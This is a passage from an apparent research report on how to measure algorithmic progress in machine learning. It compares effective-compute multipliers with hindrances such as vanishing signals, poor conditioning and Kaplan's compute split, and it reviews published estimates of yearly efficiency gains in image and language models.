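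Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed measuring both directions and making use of the difference. He wanted someone to take an old chess program on the hardware of its day and find how little compute a modern program needs to beat it. The experimenter would then take the modern program on modern hardware and find how much compute the old one needs to win. Christiano argued that the first comparison captures absolute improvement, while the second also includes adaptation to bigger computers. (He noted that the first understates progress to the extent that people have stopped writing programs for small machines.)

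In the worked example, if the old algorithm's usual budget is 10¹⁹ FLOP and the new one's is 10²⁴, the two comparisons give factors of 10 and 316. On Christiano's reading, adaptation accounts for the remaining factor of about 32. This is a problem for the hindrance account, because an algorithm can scale badly without having been a mistake. Its designers may have chosen well for the budgets they had, and a feature that wastes compute at 10²⁴ FLOP may have done little harm or even helped at 10¹⁹.

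In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how an old algorithm would perform with a modern compute budget, and almost nobody trains one at that scale. Researchers therefore train small models with the old algorithm and extrapolate, but an unnoticed floor in its scaling curve would make the result badly wrong.

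### Why a growth rate depends on the reference algorithm

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If developers adopted the new algorithm from the worked example, used it every year at the compute frontier and invented nothing else, the factor by which the old algorithm falls short would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.25, or about 42%, each year. It would rise from 18 to 316 in a little over eight years.

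An analyst who recorded this factor each year would see steady exponential progress, although the only invention came at the start. Catch-up progress would be zero, because the compute needed to reach any particular loss would change only once, when developers switched algorithms.

A refined version of the new algorithm that needs half the compute at every budget would be a real improvement. Its gain over the unrefined version stays at 2× from year to year, so the growth rate is zero. Its gain over the old algorithm is about 750× at 10²⁴ FLOP and grows by 42% a year. The two measurements use the same models and differ only in the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues report the same pattern in curves extrapolated from their experiments, where the gain grows by about 63% a year against one reference and not at all against another.

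The figure of 750 is also larger than 2 × 316 = 632, because the refined algorithm with 10²⁴ FLOP matches the unrefined one with 2 × 10²⁴, and the old algorithm is further behind at that larger budget. So even a constant multiplier can't simply be multiplied into a total when the reference line has a different slope.

Someone forecasting next year's algorithmic progress needs to estimate the gain over this year's algorithms. A high growth rate measured against a 2012 algorithm doesn't provide that estimate, because the rate can stay high for as long as compute grows, even if nobody improves on current methods.

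### One measure of performance and one threshold

Effective compute also assumes that a single measure of performance is enough. Because the gain compares amounts of compute, it doesn't depend on the units of the score. For instance, replacing the loss with its square would leave f(C) unchanged. But a score that ranks the models differently can give a completely different gain.

Davidson and colleagues found large differences of this kind when they compared techniques applied after the main stage of training. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and no gain on many more. These techniques fall outside algorithmic progress as defined here, but the same difficulty applies to it. Davidson and colleagues explain that a gain of 5 on one test needn't make a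 technique as useful as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve performance on a wide range of tasks.

Anson Ho gives an example closer to ordinary training. Language models' prediction error has fallen fairly steadily, while the length of text they can take in grew slowly until about 2022 and then increased sharply. The apparent pace of progress depends on which one an analyst tracks.

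Even when researchers agree on a measure, they have to choose the level of performance at which to compare algorithms. The choice makes no difference if the lines are parallel. In the worked example they are not, and the gain is 10 at a reducible loss of 1.59 but 100 at a reducible loss of 0.63. Erdil and Besiroglu explain why this can bias a whole study. Older methods can reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, which makes algorithms seem less important. If the target is hard, older methods might need arbitrary amounts of compute, and algorithms seem to account for almost all progress. In their image data, the choice changed the estimated pace of algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten.

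In Hernandez and Brown's training curves, the image classifier VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach, but its final accuracy was higher. VGG-11 therefore looks like a step backwards if the target is AlexNet's accuracy. If the target is VGG-11's final accuracy, the gain has no finite value, because AlexNet never reaches that accuracy in these runs.

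## How faults in architecture and optimisation waste compute

To find out why an innovation saves compute, researchers have to look at what happens inside a training run. The most convincing faults are those they could observe before anyone had a remedy, because in those cases "waste" means more than performing worse than the next algorithm.

### Signals that fade through depth

A deep network passes a signal through many layers in turn. To work out how to adjust an early layer's parameters, training traces the error at the output back through every later layer. At each layer it multiplies by a factor that measures how strongly the layer's output responds to its input. The result is the gradient, the estimate of how the loss changes with each parameter. If a typical factor is 0.9, the signal shrinks over 100 layers to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, of its original strength. If the factor is 1.1,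 the signal grows to about 14,000 times its original strength.

Plain SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so if the gradient is multiplied by 0.9 at each layer on the way back through a network of about 100 layers, the early layers barely change. Training them still takes six operations per parameter for every token. Training for longer is impractical, because the early layers would need tens of thousands of times as many steps to move as far as the last ones.

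By 2015, careful choice of the initial parameters and normalisation between layers had largely solved this problem for networks of a few dozen layers. He, Zhang and colleagues then described a different problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained two plain networks, with 18 and 34 layers, to classify photographs. The deeper network used twice as much computation per image but got 28.54% of its answers wrong, against 27.94% for the shallower one. It also did worse on the images it had trained on, so it wasn't just memorising them. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem.

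The result is odd because the deeper network could have matched the shallower one exactly by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input through unchanged. A solution at least as good therefore existed, but training failed to find it. Researchers could detect this fault by comparing the network with a smaller one of the same design, without having a better algorithm.

The remedy was the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output:

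y = x + F(x)

Here x is the input, and F(x) is what the layer, or in practice a small group of layers, calculates from it. A group with nothing useful to add now only has to push F towards zero, which is much easier than learning to copy its input. With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. The connections add no parameters and almost no computation. In the 18-layer network they sped up training but hardly changed the final error, which was 27.88%. The fault did much more harm in the deeper network, so a fixed multiplier is a poor way to describe the benefit of removing it.

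A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the connections do to the gradient. In a plain network, the gradient is a product of layer factors. In a residual network, it equals the gradient at the output multiplied by

1 + (the combined effect of the layers in between)

Skip connections in a residual network pass the signal on unchanged, so the direct signal is multiplied by 1 at each connection and doesn't shrink, however many layers there are. "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" tested this by halving the signal on every skip connection in a network of 110 layers. With 54 connections, that left 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, of the direct signal. Training failed, with an error above 20%, compared with 6.61% for the intact network.

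In another, more telling test, they replaced each residual connection with a small trainable transformation that could have learned to pass its input through unchanged. The new network could represent everything the original could and more, but its error was higher, at 12.22%, and it also did worse on the training images. If residual connections helped by expanding what the network could represent, the more flexible version should have done at least as well.

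The reason plain networks train so badly is less settled. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues checked the gradients in their plain networks and found that they were a healthy size, so they doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause. The familiar 0.9¹⁰⁰ calculation of how gradients vanish is correct, but normalisation had already mostly removed that fault. The team guessed instead that very deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. *ANCRe* (2026) lists later explanations, including that gradients in deep plain networks come to resemble random noise, and that simplified linear networks can indeed slow down exponentially with depth.

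Transformers have residual connections around every layer, and extra depth still brings less than one might hope. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, trained language models of about 400 million parameters in different shapes, making them narrower as they added layers. In the standard design, the loss rose from 2.759 with 16 layers to 2.782 with 32. In a design called hyper-connections, which carries several parallel streams of information between layers instead of one, it fell from 2.729 to 2.699. A design that lets each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on showed a similar improvement. (These are not compute-equivalent gains, because Wang's team matched parameters and the deeper models cost more to train.)

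One explanation is dilution. A residual network adds every layer's output to a running total with the same weight, so each layer's share shrinks as the total grows with depth, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded that most layers in language models do much the same thing, which is an inefficient use of depth. The plain addition that made very deep networks trainable in 2015 therefore seems to have a drawback. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the balance between width and depth hardly matters in a Transformer, which may partly be a result of this inefficient use of depth.

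Two recent Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, use related designs. It is too early to say how much they gain from depth at full size, because hyper-connections no longer showed a clear benefit from depth when Wang and colleagues scaled up to 1.6 billion parameters.

### Recurrence and distant text

At every token, the forget gate in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, multiplies each value in the cell state by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is always 0.99, about 37% of a piece of information survives 100 tokens, and 0.004% survives 1,000. The gate can stay closer to 1, but the cell state has a fixed size, so old information then takes up room that new information needs. The computation used to read an early paragraph is wasted if none of that paragraph's information remains when it becomes relevant.

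Attention reaches a token 1,000 places back through one weighted average, while a recurrent network reaches it through 1,000 successive multiplications. If this is why Transformers do better than recurrent networks, their lead should be small at the start of a passage and grow as the passage goes on.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters, but they fell behind on later ones. This is good evidence for the hindrance account, because the gap appears where we would expect it if LSTMs fail to retain earlier text. Larger Transformers also improved faster as a passage went on. Larger models evidently get more out of earlier text, so an architecture that loses it sacrifices more performance as models grow.

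But poor memory for distant text can't be the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues found a shallower scaling line for LSTMs even on passages of only 128 tokens, and a well-trained LSTM should be able to remember that far back. One possible reason is that their older training recipe traced errors back only 32 tokens at a time, so the LSTM had little chance to learn longer connections. Another is that a fixed-length state can't hold enough information even over short distances. Repeating the comparison with errors traced back through the whole passage would help to distinguish between these explanations.

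More compute only partly relieves the LSTM's memory problem. A larger LSTM has a larger state, but that state stays the same size however long the text is.

Recurrence also forces an LSTM to read tokens one at a time, so 1,024 tokens take 1,024 sequential steps. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that attention needs a constant number of sequential steps, whatever the length. The time a chip sits idle while training an LSTM doesn't appear in the FLOP count, but it limits how large an LSTM anyone can train in a month.

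Attention is also inefficient, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Some developers have returned to a fixed-size state to avoid this. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains that linear attention, the plain version of this idea, loses accuracy because it cannot overwrite what the state already holds. Newer versions can edit the state and forget parts of it at different rates. Kimi's version still combines every three such layers with one layer of attention over the whole text. A network can apparently do much of its processing recurrently, as long as it keeps some direct route to earlier tokens.

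### Uneven curvature

Amodei's other example of blocked compute was poor numerical conditioning. A model with only two parameters, x and y, is enough to show the problem. Suppose its loss is

L = ½(100x² + y²)

and training starts from x = 1, y = 1. The lowest point is at zero for both. The gradient is 100x in one direction and y in the other, so it points almost entirely along x, although both parameters have equally far to go.

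SGD subtracts the gradient times a step size. With a step size of 0.019, each step multiplies x by −0.9 and y by 0.981. After 100 steps, x is down to 0.00003 but y is still at 0.15. It takes 360 steps to bring y down to 0.001. A larger step size doesn't help, because at 0.021 each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 100 steps x has grown about 14,000-fold. The steep x direction limits the step size, which slows progress in the shallow y direction.

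If the 100 in the formula were 10, a step size of 0.18 would bring both parameters below 0.001 in 35 steps, about a tenth as many as before. The ratio is much the same for any other target, so running about 10 times as many steps makes up for the fault. Fixing the fault removes a hindrance and also multiplies effective compute by a fixed factor of about 10, so both accounts are right in this example. The gain would grow with scale only if larger models had more uneven curvature.

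Differences in input size are one source of the uneven curvature. In a simple linear model, the curvature along a parameter grows with the square of the input it multiplies, so an input ten times as large as its neighbour produces the ratio of 100 above. Normalisation layers even out the curvature by rescaling the signals inside the network to a standard size.

Adam corrects for uneven gradients by dividing each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the example, the first gradients are 100 and 1, but after the division both parameters move by about the same amount.

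In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that whether SGD wastes compute on language models compared with Adam depends on the batch size, the number of passages the optimiser averages over before each step. They trained a model of 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens with each optimiser, tuning the step size and the momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. SGD with momentum did about as well as Adam with small batches but fell far behind with large ones. In a longer run, with a billion parameters and batches of 16 passages, SGD finished slightly ahead.

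The two-parameter example suggests why batch size matters. SGD needs its 360 steps however many passages each step averages over. With 16 passages per step, that comes to 5,760 passages, and with 1,024 per step it comes to 368,640. Poor conditioning sets a minimum number of steps, and this wastes a lot of compute only if each step is expensive. (The example leaves out random noise, which is why nobody can train well on one passage at a time with large steps.)

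Conditioning only partly explains the difference between Adam and SGD. Srećković and colleagues also studied simple quadratic problems and found that Adam gained from larger batches even when the curvature was evenly distributed among the blocks of parameters, though it gained more when the curvature was uneven. They explain this by noting that Adam behaves much like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. A larger batch makes the sign more reliable, so each step makes more progress, up to a limit, whereas SGD's early progress depends on the number of steps and not on the batch size.

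Measured in FLOP, Adam's gain over SGD is large at the batch sizes that developers use and close to zero at small ones. Developers want large batches because they can spread them over thousands of chips, so Adam mainly removed an obstacle to parallel training. A single compute-equivalent gain for Adam means little without the batch size at which it was measured.

Adam adjusts each parameter separately, so it can't correct unevenness in directions that mix many parameters. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts whole matrices of parameters together. Researchers disagree about whether its advantage over AdamW is a constant factor. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one large-scale comparison in which Muon needed 52% of AdamW's compute and another in which its advantage shrank to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. A fit in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where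 to Find Them* (2025) predicts that Muon will be worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Poor settings could explain much of the decline. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Muon kept a steady lead of about 1.4× up to 1.4 billion parameters when the researchers adjusted its settings correctly for each model size. With a cruder adjustment, the lead fell below 1.1×. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also supports a lead that stays constant with scale. The fitted exponents for AdamW, Muon and a refined Muon were nearly identical, with compute savings of 1.55× for Muon and 2.01× for the refined version.

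Some evidence suggests that better optimisers can change the slope of the scaling curve. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that Muon's loss falls faster with more data than SGD's, but the comparison used batches of about a million tokens, the setting in which SGD does worst. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It describes optimisers whose advantage over AdamW grows with scale, up to a saving of about 40%, while Muon's advantage shrinks. On balance, better conditioning looks like a modest and roughly constant multiplier on effective compute, and the exceptions need testing in larger models.

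### Too many parameters and too little text

The error in Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing a compute budget between model size and training text was a fault in the training recipe, not in the architecture or optimiser. For 1,000 times as much compute, they recommended a model about 155 times as large (1,000^0.73) and only 6.5 times as much text (1,000^0.27). Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both about 32 times.

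Gundlach and colleagues combine Kaplan's recommendation with the loss formula that Hoffmann's team fitted:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited training text. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, or about one token for every nine parameters. Limited size then adds only 0.03 to the loss, but limited text adds 0.31, so doubling the model's size would barely lower the loss. The best split in this formula, about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, lowers the sum of the two terms from 0.34 to 0.22.

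At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same calculation gives 1.87 for Kaplan's split and 1.85 for the best one. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with different random starting values changes the loss by roughly 0.02. At that scale, the cost of their mistake was about as large as the noise in their measurements. (Their text and tokens differed from Hoffmann's, so the match is only approximate.)

Kaplan's team went wrong partly because they worked with small models. Gundlach and colleagues cite later studies that identify two causes. First, Kaplan's parameter count excluded the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. In a two-layer model of width 128, among the smallest the team trained, this table has 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network has about 0.4 million, so the count left out 94% of the parameters. The omission hardly matters in a large model,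 so the error varies with model size and distorts the fitted exponent. Second, the warm-up, an initial period in which the step size rises gradually, lasted the same number of steps in every run, which put short runs at a disadvantage.

The correction took two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that this was because the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Both reasons are plausible and related, since an error that matters only at a large scale has to be looked for at that scale.

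Above about 10¹⁸ FLOP, this fault wasted a larger share of compute with every increase in the budget, for as long as developers followed the rule. No fixed multiplier describes a loss that grows in this way, but the hindrance account fits it well. The complaint that waste has no independent standard doesn't apply here, because there is a best split between model size and training text for a given architecture and budget. Researchers can find it by trying different splits, without anyone first having to invent something better.

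### Chips that wait for memory

A chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory. If a calculation needs a lot of data for each operation, most of the chip stands idle while the data arrives. Faster arithmetic only makes the idle share larger.

Attention is especially prone to the problem. Comparing every token with every other in a passage of 8,192 tokens produces 67 million scores. At two bytes each, they take up 134 megabytes, far more than fits in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. Each layer of a transformer also has many attention heads, parallel copies of the operation that detect different patterns, and each head produces its own table of scores. The straightforward program writes every table to main memory and reads it back to turn the scores into weights.

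FlashAttention avoids this by handling the table in small blocks, so it never has to store the whole table. For each block, it calculates the scores in fast memory, uses them immediately, and keeps only the running totals needed to work out the final weights. The result is the same except for rounding. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the speedup at about threefold in some set-ups and less in others.

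FlashAttention's compute-equivalent gain should be 1 when measured in FLOP, which makes one published figure hard to interpret. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a combined gain of about 3.5 from FlashAttention, layer normalisation and an improved way of encoding word order. Either the other two changes account for the whole gain, or the measure includes some savings in time.

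Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces a different kind of memory traffic. As a model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in each head. The key is used to score relevance, and the value holds the information to pass on. The model must reread all these lists to generate each new token. In a hypothetical model with 80 layers and 64 heads of width 128, the lists take up about 2.6 megabytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, which is more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Multi-query attention lets all the heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the total to about 4 gigabytes.

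Josephson notes that researchers first tested the method mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value wasn't obvious. He estimates that it gives no gain in training (1×). For a given length of text it performs slightly worse than ordinary attention, though later variants have recovered most of the difference. But without it or something like it, very long texts would leave a chip's arithmetic units almost entirely idle.

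These faults are hindrances in the everyday sense, and engineers can see them by measuring how busy a chip is. They also count as multipliers in Amodei's dollar terms, but they mostly don't show up in a count of FLOP.

### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model can have more parameters without using more compute per token. If eight experts replace one sub-network and a router sends each token to one of them, that part of the model has eight times the parameters but performs almost the same number of operations per token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a comparison in which a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters clearly outperformed an ordinary model with 200 million, although both used the same compute per token.

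A supporter of the hindrance account can say that mixture-of-experts models remove the waste of using every parameter on every token, whether or not the parameter is relevant. This report defines a hindrance as something that stops added compute from improving a model as much as it could, and an ordinary Transformer does achieve less than a mixture-of-experts model.

The other faults had visible symptoms: the 34-layer network did worse than a smaller one of the same design, the LSTM fell behind at a particular place in the text, and Kaplan's split produced one large term and one tiny one. An ordinary Transformer has no comparable symptom. Its loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and someone studying only its training curves in 2019 would have had no reason to suspect that it used too many parameters per token. No one knows the right number, and a future design that uses half as many would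 show that today's mixture-of-experts models waste compute in the same way.

The multiplier account describes mixture-of-experts better, since it is limited to what people have measured, but the multiplier may not be fixed. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant factor of 2, taken from earlier studies, while *Rethinking LLM Advancement* classes the design as compute-dependent, with the largest benefits above 10²³ FLOP. Some of the paper's reasons concern memory and communication between chips, which don't affect loss per FLOP. Another reason does affect it, which is that the experts in a small model may have too little capacity to specialise. If so, the gain grows with scale because large models can make better use of the experts, which doesn't require any fault in the older design.

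## What year-by-year efficiency trends show

Researchers estimate how fast algorithms improve overall each year by comparing published models. They collect each model's release date, training compute and test results, then work out how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same results.

### Two ways to measure a trend

In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls the two main methods "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics". To draw a line on a graph, an analyst fixes a level of performance, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how fast the record falls. If the least compute used to reach some score was 10²³ FLOP in 2022 and 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in 2024, the requirement halved every year. This method needs few assumptions, but most models either miss the target or use more compute than the record, so the line is often fitted to a handful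 of points.

In the statistical method, the analyst fits a formula to data from every model, with performance depending on both compute and release date, then compares the two effects. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a test score, and models with equal compute gain 5 points a year. A year of progress is then equivalent to half of a tenfold increase in compute on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 3.2. If ten times the compute added only 5 points, the same yearly gain would be equivalent to a factor of 10. A lower estimate of the effect of compute therefore gives a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, which explains many of the disagreements below.

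Cunningham and colleagues compare the procedure with the Solow residual, which economists use to measure technical progress as the growth in output that growth in capital and labour can't explain. For language models, the residual includes whatever the formula leaves out, such as better training text, training aimed at particular tests, and errors in the compute estimates.

Studies report efficiency gains as either a halving time or a yearly factor. A halving time of 16 months is a gain of about 1.7× a year, 8 months is about 2.8×, and 4 months is 8×.

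### Image classifiers since 2012

Hernandez and Brown fixed a target. They re-ran 15 popular open-source image classifiers, with few changes to the settings, and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Between 2012 and 2019 the requirement fell by a factor of 44, which is a halving every 16 months. (The factor of 25 in their estimate of effective compute covers only the years to 2018.)

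Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to an enlarged version of an existing dataset of 124 classifiers. The model treats accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, and both quantities can grow over time. They found that the compute requirement halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Algorithms accounted for between 25% and 70% of the improvement, depending on which two well-known classifiers they compared.

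The roughly tenfold difference between easy and hard targets comes from these estimates of theirs:

| Share of images the model must classify correctly | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.72 |
| 0.70 | 7.46 |
| 0.80 | 6.71 |
| 0.84 | 5.35 |
| 0.88 | 0.67 |

Up to an accuracy of 0.84, the choice makes only a moderate difference. Nearly all the spread comes from the last row, where a halving time of 0.67 months would mean a gain of about 250,000× in a year, which can't be a real rate. An accuracy of 0.88 was close to the record at the time, so presumably only a few recent models had reached it, and a line fitted to a few points over a short period can have almost any slope.

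Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their halving time is shorter than 16 months. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and anyone who re-runs an old model today uses modern software libraries that its designers didn't have. The first reason fits their table poorly, because at an accuracy of 0.60, slightly below AlexNet's, the halving time is already 7.7 months. The second matters only where they worked out a model's compute from the hours its chips ran, since a faster library doesn't change the number of operations. Differences in the data and the method may explain more of the gap than either reason.

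### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues put their effective parameters and effective tokens into the loss formula from Hoffmann's team:

L = E + A / (N · e^(g(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D · e^(h(Y − Y₀)))^β

The compute requirement halves every ln 2/(g + h) years, where g and h are the growth rates introduced earlier. A, B, α and β are other constants.

They collected over 400 models to fit the constants, and 231 of them had all the necessary information. Each had a published result for predicting either Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They tried about 90 variants of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit. In most variants, they set the irreducible loss E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it, but this made little difference to the halving time.

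The preferred variant gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which assumes that the variant's formula is correct. Pooling the ten best variants gives a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of between 1.6× and 256× per year. The median is fairly stable, but the data rule out very little at the fast end.

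The study used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit between scaling and algorithms. The method swaps in the newer model's size, amount of training text and efficiency one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the improvement from each swap. Scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, for instance, the split was 81% to 19%.

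These shares depend on a formula that treats the effects of date and scale as separate. If the Transformer's main benefit was to make large models worth training, some of the progress attributed to scaling should be credited to the architecture. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their estimate for the Transformer could be too low for the same reason. They estimate that it alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute (with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress.

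The often-quoted gain of 22,000× comes from extending Ho and colleagues' trend from 2014, the date of their earliest model with known compute, to 2023. This figure is very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months gives about 22,000×, and 8.4 months gives about 7,400×. They call the extrapolation naive and note that they never observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data.

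They also looked for changes in pace by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the difference was slight for any other dividing year. When they excluded all Transformers, they estimated a rate of 8.8 months, but the interval was so wide that it included no progress.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies measure performance on benchmarks, sets of test questions or tasks, instead of prediction error. Models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. They assumed that a model's capability is

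capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, because such models share a training recipe. The average over three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute requirement fell about sixfold a year.

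Estimating k within a single model family is a good way to stop newer algorithms from inflating the estimated benefit of compute, but each family has only four models. The estimated efficiency gain is 4× a year with k from Llama 2 and 20× with k from Llama 3.1, and the intervals across families run from 1× to 50×. The newest family has the shallowest line, which would contradict the idea that newer recipes make better use of scale, but four models are too few to establish that.

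*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It also has to estimate the benefit of compute from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3.1.

Scher plotted the least compute that models released between 2023 and 2025 had used to reach each five-point step on an index averaging ten benchmarks. The median rate of decline across steps was 16× a year, and the mean, using his own weights, was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. His overall estimate, which also draws on other research, is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

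These are rates of catch-up progress, and they include some savings that don't carry over to the frontier. A small model can learn from the output of a larger one, and the larger model's training compute doesn't count towards the small model's total. Scher also used each model's highest setting for reasoning effort, so part of some recent models' scores comes from compute used after training.

The individual steps range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The highest figure comes from a step that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same step with an estimated tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week.

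A critic argued that Grok 3 and one large Llama model accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Their views were closer than they first seemed, since for one level of the index Scher predicted that the requirement would fall twentyfold in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted about thirteenfold.

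In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked how much of a model's performance comes from its developer's private techniques. They fitted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, to training compute, three release periods and the identity of the developer. They treated the remaining variation in scores as specific to each model.

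Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance across all the models, and 45% among those from major developers. Depending on the sample, the developer explained 14–34%, progress shared by the whole field explained only 3–10%, and 32–47% was specific to the model. The share for shared progress is small because the models span only two and a half years and some used more than a thousand times as much compute as others, so it doesn't mean that progress was slow.

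Shared progress between the first and last periods amounted to a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5× a year, since the midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute that reached a fixed, fairly low score. Over about two years it fell 50-fold among major developers, or 7× a year, and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers, or about 90× a year. These rates all come from a single dataset, yet their range is nearly as wide as in the whole literature. The 3.5× rate is the average gain across all developers, and the 90× rate reflects the most efficient small model anyone built.

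At the frontier, they attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which dwarfs a shared gain of 7.5×. (The last of these models is GPT-4.5, whose compute outsiders can only estimate.)

The table gives most of the central estimates as Anson Ho lists them, with the rate derived from Mertens and colleagues added.

| Source | Measure of performance | Yearly reduction in compute | Reported range |
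|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction error | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 2×–50× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks | 3× | 2×–40× |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 20× | 2×–200× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | about 3.5× | none for this rate |

Ho's best guess, which includes improvements in later stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says it could easily change. He is uneasy that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3's training recipe about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, because the two models' designs have a lot in common. He suspects that better training text and gains that grow with scale account for the rest of the gain. A direct comparison of GPT-3 with OpenAI's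 gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but does much better on exam questions, gives a lower figure of 2× to 5× a year.

Later publications in 2026 have mostly recombined these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), which also cites Scher, quotes 3× to 60×. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates to get about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. He wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support, so he relied mainly on a source that measures the cost of running models, and his result is only partly about training. He notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

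### Why a smooth exponential doesn't settle the question

The steadiness of a 3× or 10× yearly rate is mostly an assumption of these studies, so it is weak evidence for the multiplier account. In Ho and colleagues' preferred formula, efficiency can only grow exponentially, and by the same factor at every compute budget. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate each year separately, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. Mertens and colleagues let the pace vary between periods but assume that each period's gain is the same for small and large models. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they assumed that the gain doesn't depend on scale because they lacked the data to test this.

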